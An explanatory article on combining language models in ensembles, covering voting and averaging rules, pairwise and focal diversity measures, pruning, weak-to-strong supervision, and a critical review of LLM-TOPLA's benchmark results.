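# Ensembles of language models: diversity, pruning and weak-to-strong collaboration

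## How language models are combined and how their diversity is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, write and program. An ensemble of language models is a group of models that work on the same question, together with a rule that turns their outputs into one answer. Models from different developers differ in size, training data and method, so one model may correctly answer a question that another gets wrong. Ensembles are meant to take advantage of these differences. Researchers were already combining small neural networks in the early 1990s, and part of the theory below dates from then.

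Ensembles work only if their members fail on different questions. If every member gives the same wrong answer, no rule for choosing among their answers can select the right one.

The models available for combination form the pool, each model that ends up in the ensemble is a member, and the rule or trained model that joins the members' outputs is the combiner. Pools can be very large. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), counted more than 182,000 language models hosted in the public library of the company Hugging Face. In an ensemble, every member stays whole and runs separately, whereas model merging mixes the parameters of several networks into one new network.

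### Ways of combining outputs

The simplest way to combine models is a majority vote, which returns the answer given by more than half of the members. It suits questions with short answers that can be compared exactly, such as a multiple-choice letter, a number, or a yes or no. It does not work for essays, because two good essays on the same topic will almost never match word for word. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024), an earlier survey, attributes the difficulty to the kind of output. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a language model produces a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and different models split text into different tokens.

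In a weighted vote, each member has a weight, and the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. One classical weight comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that trains weak classifiers one after another, each time putting more emphasis on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives this weight for two-way questions as log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the member's error rate. A member that errs 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that errs 30% of the time gets 0.85, and one that errs half the time, which is no better than random guessing, gets zero.

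It is also possible to combine models before any of them has finished an answer. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the combiner can average these probabilities across members, with or without weights:

$$p(\text{token}) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(\text{token}), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The combiner picks a token from the averaged distribution, appends it to the text and sends the longer text to every member for the next step. Averaging can give a different answer from voting. Suppose two members each put 55% on "7" and 45% on "9", while a third puts 10% on "7" and 90% on "9". A vote returns "7" by two to one. The averages are 40% for "7" and 60% for "9", so averaging returns "9" because the third member's strong preference outweighs the weak preferences of the other two. Whether this helps depends on whether the third member is more likely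 to be right when it is more confident.

The practical obstacle is that models can have different vocabularies, so their token probabilities cannot be combined directly. Chen and colleagues describe several solutions. GaC merges all the vocabularies into one and projects each model's probabilities onto it, while DeePEn and EVA map the probabilities into a shared space. UniTe saves computation by averaging only over each model's most probable tokens. PackLLM resets the models' weights at every step according to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the preceding text. Agrawal and colleagues point out another problem that these methods do not solve. Models generate text one token at a time, so a mistake in an early token carries over into everything that follows.

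The last option is to have another model read the members' full answers and write a new one. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) distinguishes methods that aggregate the answers directly from those that select some of the answers and generate a new one from them. A rewriting model can handle essays and proofs, where voting fails. It can also produce an answer that no member gave, which may be a correction or a new mistake. It adds a model call that cannot start until the slowest member finishes.

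Chen and colleagues also count two money-saving arrangements as ensembles. A router predicts which model will do best on a question and runs only that one. A cascade starts with a small model and moves on to larger ones only if the answer looks inadequate. Neither has models correct each other on every question, which is when error diversity matters.

### What a vote gains, and over what

Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, meaning that one model's failure does not change the probability that the others fail. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% without further training.

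If the three members are instead identical, they are always right or wrong together, so the vote scores 70%. Only the overlap of their errors has changed; the combiner and the individual accuracies are the same as before.

Even when members' errors are independent, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member. Suppose one member scores 90% and the other two score 70%. The vote is right if all three are right (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441), if the strong member and exactly one weak member are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.378), or if only the two weak members are right (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049). The vote's accuracy is therefore 86.8%, below the strong member's 90%.

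| Three members | Average member | Best member | Majority vote | Gain over the average member | Gain over the best member | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, independent | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.4% | +8.4 points | +8.4 points | 97.3% |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, identical | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 90%, 70%, 70%, independent | 76.7% | 90.0% | 86.8% | +10.1 points | −3.2 points | 99.1% |

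Whether an ensemble shows a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. The uneven ensemble in the bottom row has the largest gain in the table over its average member, but running all three models gives a worse result than using the best one, the 90% model, alone.

The vote differs from the strong member's answer only when both weak members disagree with it. This corrects an error on 4.9% of questions but overturns a correct answer on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1%, so accuracy falls by 3.2 points. For the corrections to outnumber the new errors, each weak member would need an accuracy above 75%.

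Oracle accuracy, in the last column, is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. For the uneven trio it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 99.1%. This is an upper bound for any combiner that picks among the members' answers, even when a paper presents it as a result. Reaching it would require knowing which member to trust on every question. A high oracle accuracy therefore means that at least one member usually has the correct answer, but a practical combiner may not find it.

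Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses gain over the best member as the main measure and calls it deliberately stringent. This seems right, because if a vote cannot beat its strongest member, diversity does not justify voting on grounds of accuracy. Kim grants that cost, latency and uncertainty about which model is best also matter. The uncertainty matters because the "best member" is usually the model that scored highest on some sample of questions, and another may do better on new ones. A vote can therefore be useful as protection against choosing the wrong model, even when it does not beat the one identified as best in hindsight.

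### What pruning is for

Pruning an ensemble means choosing a subset of the models in the pool and dropping the rest. Elsewhere, the word often means deleting weights inside a network. The most obvious reason to prune is cost, since every member has to process every question. A majority vote needs nine independent members, each 70% accurate, to reach 90.1% accuracy, which a single 90% model roughly matches in one call. Pruning can also reduce latency, because the combiner has to wait for the slowest member.

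But pruning can also raise accuracy. Dropping both weak members from the uneven trio raises it from 86.8% to 90%. AdaBoost weighting gives the same result without dropping any models. The strong member's weight is 2.20 and the weak members' combined weight is 1.69, so the weighted vote always matches the strong member's answer, and running the two weak models adds computation without changing the output.

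The hard part is searching for the best combination of models. A pool of ten models contains 1,013 subsets with two or more members, and a pool of thirty contains more than a billion. The number of pairs grows far more slowly, from 45 to 435. Measuring diversity pair by pair is attractive partly because, if a few hundred comparisons could indicate which models complement each other, nobody would need to try the billion combinations.

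### Right and wrong answers in pairs

Most such measures start from a table that Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) use for two classifiers in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*. It works equally well for two language models. Both models answer the same N questions, and the table shows how many questions both got right, only the first got right, only the second got right, and both got wrong.

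| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | a | b |
| **Model A wrong** | c | d |

Disagreement is (b + c)/N, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Double fault is d/N, the share that both answer wrongly. For a larger ensemble, each measure is the average over all pairs. On 100 questions, two independent models with 70% accuracy have a = 49, b = 21, c = 21 and d = 9, so their disagreement is 42% and their double fault is 9%. Two identical models with 70% accuracy have a disagreement of zero and a double fault of 30%. If two models with 70% accuracy never both answered the same question wrongly, their disagreement would be 60%, their double fault zero and their oracle accuracy 100%.

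The word "disagreement" is slightly misleading, because a multiple-choice question falls in cell d even when the two models give different wrong answers. This doesn't matter for a strict majority vote, where two wrong answers are two missing votes whether or not they match. Under a plurality rule, where the most common answer wins even without a majority, different wrong answers do less harm than identical ones, but the table counts them the same way.

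The two measures are also related to accuracy. Kim notes that a pair's average error rate exactly equals its double fault plus half its disagreement, because a question that both models miss counts fully toward the average and a question that only one misses counts half. In the independent example, 9% + 21% = 30%. Among pairs with the same average accuracy, more disagreement therefore always means less double fault. This need not hold among pairs with different average accuracies, where a pair can show high disagreement merely because one of its models is often wrong.

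Diversity measures averaged over pairs of members do not determine how accurate a vote will be, even when the members' accuracy is held fixed. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with 30 questions and three members, each right on exactly 18 of them (60%). The average disagreement is 51% and the average double fault is 14%, compared with 48% and 16% for independent members of the same accuracy. By both measures, this team is more diverse than an independent one. But its vote is right on only 17 questions (56.7%), which is fewer than each member gets alone and below the 64.8% that independent members would reach by voting.

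The vote falls below 60% because of how the correct answers are distributed across the questions. On 13 of the 30 questions, exactly one member is right and the other two outvote it. At least one member is right on every question, so the oracle accuracy is 100%. With each member still answering 18 questions correctly, a different distribution could have put the vote's accuracy anywhere from 40% to 90%. It reaches 90% when the correct answers come in twos, just enough to win each question, and drops to 40% when they come either in threes, one more than necessary, or alone.

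### A clean result for averages, and why votes lack one

For numerical predictions there is a theorem that makes the value of diversity exact. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered networks that each predict a real number and an ensemble that outputs their weighted average. Write $v_i$ for the prediction of member i, $\bar v$ for the average and $y$ for the true value. With non-negative weights that sum to one,

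$$(\bar v - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (v_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

An ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. Suppose the true value is 10 and two equally weighted members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The ensemble predicts 10.5, and each member is 2.5 away from it, so the spread is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25.

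Since the spread cannot be negative, the ensemble's error never exceeds the average error of its members, and for a given average error, more spread always means a lower ensemble error. The spread does not depend on $y$, so it can be estimated on questions without known answers. Krogh and Vedelsby also observed that a member can be so poor, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero, which amounts to an early argument for pruning. The theorem does not guarantee that the ensemble beats its best member. In the example the ensemble beats both members, but if the true value had been 8, the member that predicted 8 would have had no error and the ensemble would have been off by 2.5.

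Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this result holds only for squared error with an averaging combiner, although people often cite it to explain why ensembles in general work. For answers that are simply right or wrong, they prove that under any combiner the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the true answer. This means that no measure computed from the members' outputs alone can equal that difference, whereas spread does for averages under squared error.

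Disagreement among voting models reduces error when the majority is right and increases it when the majority is wrong, so the amount of disagreement alone doesn't show whether voting helps. Suppose two of three models answer yes and one answers no. If yes is correct, voting lowers the error from the models' average of one third to zero. If no is correct, voting raises the error from an average of two thirds to one.

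Ensembles that average token probabilities are usually scored by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Wood and colleagues show that such an ensemble never has a higher cross-entropy than its members have on average, although the size of the gain depends on the correct answer. If two members give the correct token probabilities of 90% and 10%, their cross-entropies are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. The averaged probability is 50%, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, better than the members' average but worse than the better member's 0.11. Wood and colleagues advise against maximising diversity for its own sake, because although diversity reduces the ensemble's error, the choices that increase it may also increase the members' own errors.

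### How well diversity measures predict a gain

In the absence of a theorem, one can still ask whether diversity predicts the success of a vote in practice. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten measures, disagreement and double fault among them. They began with artificial members, generated so that all had about the same accuracy and every pair overlapped to about the same degree. Here every measure tracked the gain over the best member almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.93 in absolute value. (A rank correlation of 1 or −1 means that one quantity orders the ensembles exactly as the other does, or in exact reverse; 0 means no relation.)

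They then listed all 563 ways that three members, each 60% accurate, can distribute their correct answers over 30 questions. The 56.7% example comes from this list. The members were still equally accurate, but some pairs could now overlap more than others. The correlation fell to about 0.5 for nine of the ten measures.

The relationship between diversity and ensemble performance was much weaker on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker took measurements of breast masses from 569 patients and split ten features among three simple classifiers in every possible way, which gave 14,700 teams that had to tell benign from malignant. The correlations between the diversity measures and the majority vote's gain over the best member lay between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value. Contrary to expectation, teams with higher double fault, whose members failed together more often, had slightly larger gains. A plausible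 reason is that these teams had weaker members and so more room to improve, which again shows how diversity measures are entangled with accuracy. In further tests with nine members, the average correlation between diversity and ensemble accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the data and on how the team was built. Individual results varied widely. On one data set of speech sounds, double fault correlated at −0.95 with the accuracy of the vote when the members were small neural networks, but with linear classifiers on the same data, no measure had a correlation stronger than −0.43.

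Shipp and Kuncheva, working with three-member ensembles on two data sets, likewise found a reasonable correlation with majority voting only for double fault and for one other measure, the "difficulty" of the questions. They were not surprised, since both measures are indirectly connected to the ensemble's accuracy. Computing double fault requires the correct answers to the test questions, which could instead be used to score the vote directly. A diversity measure is therefore useful only if it takes less computation than scoring every subset or generalizes better to new questions.

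Kuncheva and Whitaker considered the motive for building diverse ensembles sound but the problem of measuring diversity unsolved. They acknowledged limits in their tests, including the small number of members and gains so small that any measure might miss them. Their ensembles consisted of simple classifiers, which differ greatly from language models with their strongly correlated errors. The study also predates newer measures such as focal diversity, which is computed on the questions that each member in turn fails. Its results are still the reason to ask for evidence when someone selects an ensemble by its diversity.

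### Weak supervisors and strong students

Ensembles can also serve as teachers. The setting comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI of how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Small models stand in for the people. The researchers train a small model on correct answers, let it label new questions, and train a larger model, the strong student, on those partly wrong labels. For comparison they train a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, which gives the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

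$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. The methods did not work consistently across all settings. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several variants and saw possible signs of consistent improvement only from the confidence term.

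PGR can make small gains look large when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, a student that improves from 71% to 71.5% raises its PGR from 0.5 to 0.75. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. For both reasons, it helps to look at the raw accuracies as well.

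*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary errors to explain how a student model can surpass its teacher. A student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% could yield a trained student with 75%, perhaps partly because the student already correctly answers some questions that the teacher gets wrong. Error diversity therefore matters between teacher and student as well as among the members of an ensemble, and several weak experts with different gaps might make a better teacher than one.

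### When the test questions change

Every choice described so far, including the weights and which models to keep after pruning, depends on a sample of questions. Results on new questions from the same source as the sample are in-distribution, and results on questions from a different source are out-of-distribution. The difference between the sources is called a distribution shift. Agrawal and colleagues count two situations as out-of-distribution: a different dataset for the same task, and harder questions than those used in training. Their definition doesn't cover a move to a new field, such as from general knowledge to medicine or finance. That may be a larger shift, since a model can perform well in one field and very poorly in another.

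People can label easy examples cheaply but may be unable to label the hardest ones, so weak-to-strong researchers train models on the easy part of a dataset and test them on the hard part. Burns and colleagues call success at this easy-to-hard generalization. The shift to harder questions can turn a majority vote's gain into a loss, because voting among equally accurate, independent members improves accuracy only when each member is right more than half the time. Three independent members at 70% accuracy score 78.4% by voting, a gain of 8.4 points. If harder questions lower each member's accuracy to 40%, the vote scores 35.2%, a loss of 4.8 points, even if the members remain independent.

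Moving to a new field can also lower an ensemble's accuracy by making its learned weights unsuitable. In the uneven trio, weights learned at accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% make the combiner follow the strong member on every question. Suppose that this member drops to 60% in the new field while the others stay at 70%, with errors still independent. The weighted vote then scores 60%, while a plain majority vote, which was less accurate on the original questions, scores 74.2%.

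## LLM-TOPLA: choosing a small ensemble by the diversity of its errors

Kuncheva and Whitaker found that diversity measures gave little guidance on which simple classifiers would vote well together. In *LLM-TOPLA*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) nevertheless chose language models mainly by a new diversity measure. They also replaced the vote with a combiner trained on correct answers, so a good result could come from members that fail on different questions, from the combiner's training, or from both.

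The researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked with a pool of eight open models: Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b, three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), and Mistral's Mistral-7b and Mixtral-8x7b. Mixtral contains several expert sub-networks, so the researchers sometimes call it an ensemble, but here it counts as a single member.

### From a pool to a trained ensemble

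The user supplies questions with correct answers and a list of available models. TOPLA sends some or all of the questions to every model and stores the outputs. It then scores subsets of the models by how differently their members fail and, where the task allows, by how accurate they are. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, returns a short list of high-scoring subsets, and TOPLA picks one at random. Finally, it trains a combiner on the chosen models' outputs and the correct answers. Only the chosen models and the combiner have to run for new questions.

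Because the pick is random, a second run could produce a different ensemble. Tekin and colleagues report results for one subset per benchmark, so it is unclear how much the results would have differed for the other subsets on the short list.

### Focal diversity

LLM-TOPLA computes focal diversity by taking each member in turn as the focal member and keeping only the questions it answers wrongly. On those questions, it calculates the probability that a randomly chosen member is wrong and the probability that two different randomly chosen members are both wrong. If errors rarely coincide, the second probability is small compared with the first.

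Kim gives a clear notation for this. Let S be the number of members and $F_q$ the number of members that fail on question q. For focal member i, averaging over the questions that i fails,

$$P_{1,i} = \text{average of } \frac{F_q}{S}, \qquad P_{2,i} = \text{average of } \frac{F_q(F_q-1)}{S(S-1)}, \qquad \rho_i = 1 - \frac{P_{2,i}}{P_{1,i}}.$$

The focal diversity of the ensemble is the average of $\rho_i$ over its members. It is 0 if all the members fail whenever one does, and 1 if no two members fail on the same question. In the latter case, a majority vote of three or more members is always right.

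Suppose three models answer ten questions. A fails questions 1 and 2, B fails questions 2 and 3, and C fails only question 4.

| Question | Members that fail | Chance that one random member fails | Chance that two random members both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 1/3 | 0 |

For A, only questions 1 and 2 count. The average chance of a single failure on them is 1/2 and the average chance of a joint failure is 1/6, so A's score is 1 − (1/6)/(1/2) = 2/3. B's score is also 2/3, from questions 2 and 3. C never fails together with another member, so its score is 1. The focal diversity of the trio is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78.

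A majority vote of this trio gets nine of the ten questions right, missing only question 2, where A and B outvote C. C alone also gets nine right, so the vote does not improve on the best member, despite a focal diversity of 0.78 and an oracle accuracy of 100%.

The measure also does not depend on how often a given pattern of failures occurs. If every failure in the example happened on two questions instead of one, the focal diversity would still be 0.78, but the vote would be correct on only eight of the ten questions.

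Accuracy can still affect the score, because accurate models have fewer chances to fail together. Three members with independent errors have a focal diversity of 0.569 if each is 70% accurate and 0.825 if each is 90% accurate, and the whole difference comes from accuracy. One of the main arguments for the measure is that when Tekin and colleagues plotted every subset of their pool, subsets with higher focal diversity performed better. But some correlation would appear even if focal diversity only rewarded accurate members. In a later audit of three-member votes, Kim found almost no link between focal diversity and the gain over the best member after controlling for accuracy.

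The definition needs a judgement of right or wrong, which free text does not provide. For summaries and other long answers, LLM-TOPLA counts each word of the reference answer that is missing from the model's output as an error.

### Searching for the best subset

Since focal diversity says nothing directly about how many questions an ensemble gets right, the pruning score adds a term for accuracy:

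$$r = w_1 \lambda + w_2 a, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

where λ is the subset's focal diversity and a its accuracy on validation questions, which are labelled questions set aside for making such choices. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, Tekin and colleagues set $w_1$ to 0.6 and $w_2$ to 0.4. The trio in the example would score 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.83. With these weights, a subset that is ten percentage points less accurate than another still wins if its focal diversity is more than 0.067 higher. For tasks with free-text answers, the researchers used focal diversity alone.

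The genetic algorithm represents each subset as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per model in the pool. It starts with random strings, keeps the ones with the highest pruning scores and joins parts of them to form new strings. It stops when the best score has not changed for 100 generations. The search can miss the best subset, but it avoids scoring every subset.

With five models in the pool, the genetic algorithm took 9.9 seconds and an exhaustive search took 9.4. With ten models the times were 24.5 and 228 seconds, and with fifteen they were 41.8 and 509 seconds, a speed-up of about 12 times. However, the text of LLM-TOPLA claims a speed-up of five orders of magnitude at fifteen models, and elsewhere one of more than 100 times. The larger claim would require the exhaustive search to take 48 days. Going from ten models to fifteen also multiplies the number of subsets by 32 but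 the exhaustive search time by only 2.2, so these timings are a poor basis for predicting the speed-up in larger pools.

The speed of the search hardly mattered for the experiments. A pool of eight models has only 247 subsets with two or more members, so an exhaustive search could have scored all of them within a few minutes.

A better argument for the diversity score is that it avoids training a combiner for every subset. Scoring subsets directly takes little compute when the members simply vote, but much more when each subset needs a trained combiner. The smaller of TOPLA's two combiners took about 20 seconds to train on mathematics questions, so training it for 247 subsets would take 83 minutes. The larger one took 2.4 hours on news summaries, and training it for each of the 57 subsets available on that task would take nearly six days. Even a rough guide to good subsets could be useful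 in such cases, provided that it beats simpler guides such as the members' accuracy.

### Two trained combiners

TOPLA-Weighted works on questions with short answers. For a multiple-choice question, each member supplies a probability for every option, so three members and four options give twelve numbers. These go into a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, about 12,000 parameters in total. The network outputs a new probability for each option and is trained to put more probability on the correct one.

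Despite its name, the combiner can vary the weight it gives each member from one question to the next. For example, it can learn to follow Mixtral when Mixtral puts nearly all its probability on one option, and to rely on Gemma-7b when Mixtral splits its probability between two. It can therefore choose an option that only a minority of members ranked first, or even one that no member ranked first if several ranked it a close second.

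Mathematics problems have no fixed list of options, so TOPLA runs each member on the same question several times, with an instruction to reason step by step, and uses the frequency of each answer as its probability. If a model answers 18 in seven of ten attempts and 24 in the other three, those answers get 70% and 30%. A model's answers should vary more when it is less certain. This adds computation, since three members with ten attempts each need 30 model runs per question.

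TOPLA-Summary handles free-text answers. It is a language model with 149 million parameters, much smaller than most members of the pool. It reads the question followed by each member's full answer, then writes its own answer. Markers in the input show which member wrote each answer, so the model can learn that some members are more reliable than others. Tekin and colleagues made it by training the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), an existing network for long documents, to reproduce the correct answers.

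TOPLA uses LED because the combiner's input is long. An ordinary language model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the work. LED compares most tokens only with their neighbours inside a sliding window, so the work grows in proportion to the length, and the combiner can read about 16,000 tokens. The exception is the question's tokens, which TOPLA compares with the entire input to relate each member's answer to what the user asked. When the researchers removed the window and the special treatment of the question one after the other, performance was worse on every benchmark they tried.

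In one LLM-TOPLA example, the combiner overruled a majority of the models. The question was which card game is said to have inspired Mendeleev's layout of the periodic table. Gemma-7b and Llama-70b answered Uno, which would have won a vote, while Mixtral answered "Solitaire, rearranging cards". TOPLA-Summary produced "solitare", the right game, misspelled.

### Results on multiple-choice and mathematics questions

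Tekin and colleagues tested TOPLA-Weighted on four benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics word problems. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier language models, and the ARC Challenge set has harder school-level reasoning questions.

| Benchmark | Members | Best member | TOPLA-Weighted | Gain over the best member |
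|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma-7b, Llama-70b, Mixtral | 70.53% (Mixtral) | 72.77% | +2.24 points |
| GSM8K, ten attempts | Phi-2, Gemma-7b, Mixtral | 71.16% (Mixtral) | 79.01% | +7.85 points |
| BBH | Phi-2, Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b, Llama-70b, Mixtral | 44.55% (Phi-2) | 54.05% | +9.50 points |
| ARC Challenge | the same five | 63.29% (Mixtral) | 64.19% | +0.90 points |

The four gains differ in size, and the smallest may not be meaningful. The MMLU figure is an average over 20 random divisions of the questions into training and test sets, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points for TOPLA and 0.95 for Mixtral. The MMLU gain is about twice either standard deviation.

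A majority vote of all eight models scored 68.06% on MMLU, 2.47 points below Mixtral alone. Weak members such as Gemma-2b (40.78%) and Llama-7b (42.62%) probably lowered its score. TOPLA beat this vote by 4.71 points, but it both dropped five models and replaced the vote with a trained network. The published comparison does not include a majority vote of the three chosen models, which would have separated the two effects.

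The gain on MMLU also depended on access to the models' probabilities. The researchers repeated the test using only the text of answers from a commercial service. Mixtral then scored 64.82% and TOPLA-Weighted 65.75%, a gain of 0.93 points that is no larger than the standard deviation. The service returned the same output each time they repeated a question, so they could not estimate a model's confidence by counting its answers.

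On GSM8K the answers did vary, and the ensemble did much better. TOPLA-Weighted gained 5.99 points over the best member with one attempt per question and 7.85 with ten. TOPLA-Summary gained between four and five points in both settings. The researchers attribute TOPLA-Summary's weaker result with ten attempts to the larger number of wrong lines of reasoning in its input, and say that the frequency counts in TOPLA-Weighted help to filter these out.

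The best competing method on GSM8K was More Agents, which asks one model the same question many times and takes a vote on the answers. With Llama-70b it scored 77.00%, two points below TOPLA. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tekin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this baseline with 40 attempts per question, compared with 30 model runs for TOPLA. But Llama-70b scored only 56.52% with ten attempts in the original TOPLA experiments. Thirty more attempts seem unlikely to add 20 points, so the prompts or other settings probably differed. If Llama-70b could reach 77% in TOPLA's setting, it would have been the best model in the pool, and TOPLA's gain over the best model would have been far smaller than 7.85 points.

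### Results on short answers and summaries

The most striking improvements were on free-text tasks. SearchQA contains questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. TOPLA-Summary reached an F1 score of 48.13, compared with 16.04 for the best member, Mixtral. On XSum, where the task is to summarise a news article in one sentence, TOPLA-Summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 54.32, compared with 26.46 for the best member, Llama-70b, and 26.43 for Gemma-7b. These gains are large but smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The F1 score rose by a factor of 3 rather than 3.9, and ROUGE-1 rose by 27.9 points rather than "more than 38".

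F1 penalises an answer for missing and extra words, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so both scores depend on style as well as content. Mixtral's "Solitaire, rearranging cards" names the right game, but its two extra words reduce its F1 score to 0.5 out of 1. A combiner trained on thousands of reference answers learns their usual length and phrasing, while the members had only a short prompt to guide them.

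As a control, Tekin and colleagues trained the same LED network on the same tasks with only the question or the article as input, without the members' answers. This shows how much training can achieve without the ensemble.

| Benchmark and score | Best member, no extra training | LED trained without members' answers | TOPLA-Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ROUGE-1 | 26.46 | 51.36 | 54.32 |
| SearchQA, F1 | 16.04 | 16.39 | 48.13 |
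| GSM8K, accuracy with ten attempts | 71.16 | 3.34 | 75.57 |
| MMLU, accuracy with text answers | 64.82 | 54.27 | 65.44 |

On XSum, training accounted for 89% of the total improvement over Llama-70b. A single small network, trained without the pool's answers, gained 24.9 points, and adding the answers of four large language models gained the last three. Anyone who has 40,000 articles with reference summaries could get most of the benefit by fine-tuning one LED model, which would cost much less to run. The type of network matters, since after fine-tuning Google's T5 reached only 26.82 and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 15.5.

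The researchers also compare TOPLA with two specialised summarisation systems, Pegasus and BRIO, which score 49.77 and 49.07 on ROUGE-1. The LED network alone beats both, which again suggests that the ensemble is not the main cause of TOPLA's higher score. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, TOPLA's lead over Pegasus shrinks to 0.2 points.

The result differs on SearchQA, where the best member and the trained network each score about 16 alone, but the network reaches 48 when it combines the members' answers. A network of 149 million parameters cannot store enough facts to do well on *Jeopardy!* questions. The members produce many of the right answers but include other text or disagree with one another. The combiner learned to find the answer and write it in the expected form. The control does not show whether this requires several members. A combiner trained to read and shorten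 only Llama-70b's answers might have closed much of the gap, in which case error diversity would explain little of the improvement.

The members are indispensable on GSM8K, where the network alone solves 3% of the problems. The MMLU results are harder to interpret because the small network alone scored 54.27%, above the 51.60% that Llama-70b got when it answered in text. The network may have learned patterns specific to MMLU from its training questions, or Llama-70b may have lost points because its answers were hard to parse. Llama-70b scored 69.39% when the researchers used its probabilities instead.

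### How much came from diversity

For the most part, TOPLA selected the most accurate models. On MMLU, its pruning step chose the three best models in the pool, Mixtral, Llama-70b and Gemma-7b. On GSM8K, it again chose the three best, Mixtral, Gemma-7b and Phi-2. On SearchQA, it chose Mixtral, Llama-70b and Gemma-7b, which have the three highest F1 scores. Ranking the models by their scores and keeping the top three would have produced the same ensembles without measuring focal diversity.

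On SearchQA, the pruning score did not include accuracy, yet focal diversity alone selected the three strongest models. This fits the calculation above, in which independent members score higher just by being more accurate. It does not prove that the measure is redundant, because a ranking by accuracy does not show how many models to keep, and a different pool might contain two strong models that make the same mistakes.

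The choice departed from the ranking only on XSum. The selected subset of four included Mixtral, whose ROUGE-1 score of 19.29 was the lowest among the five models with published results, and left out Mistral-7b, which scored 22.40. This is the clearest case of diversity outweighing individual performance. XSum is also the benchmark where the members added just three points beyond what fine-tuning achieved.

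Tekin and colleagues tested pruning separately by training the same combiners on the outputs of the whole pool. The pruned ensembles were more accurate on MMLU and GSM8K and about equally good on SearchQA and XSum, though the paper shows these results in a chart without giving the numbers. The test supports pruning, because dropping more than half of the models saved computation without hurting performance. It is weaker evidence for choosing models by diversity, because the pruned ensembles were compared with the whole pool, which included models that solved fewer than 20% of the GSM8K problems. Settling the matter would require comparing the most diverse subset with the most accurate subset of the same size, but those two subsets are identical on three of the four benchmarks.

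The gain on BBH raises a similar doubt. At 9.5 points, it is the largest among the multiple-choice benchmarks, but the ensemble used all five models for which the researchers list scores, so pruning by diversity can't explain much of it. The trained combiner is a more likely source, because it was trained on examples from the same 23 tasks and could learn which answers each model tends to overuse.

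The follow-up study provides more direct support for focal diversity. Two of the TOPLA researchers and colleagues at Cisco built RL-Focal, a system that learns by trial and error which models to consult as questions arrive. On GSM8K, Tekin and colleagues gave RL-Focal's selection component either focal diversity, one of three older diversity measures, or no diversity measure. The version with focal diversity was the most accurate and the second cheapest to run. This test of the measure is fairer because the alternatives also chose subsets, but it covers only one benchmark and the measure's inventors ran it. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) extends focal diversity and genetic pruning to models that answer questions about images.

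### Labelled data, new tasks and newer models

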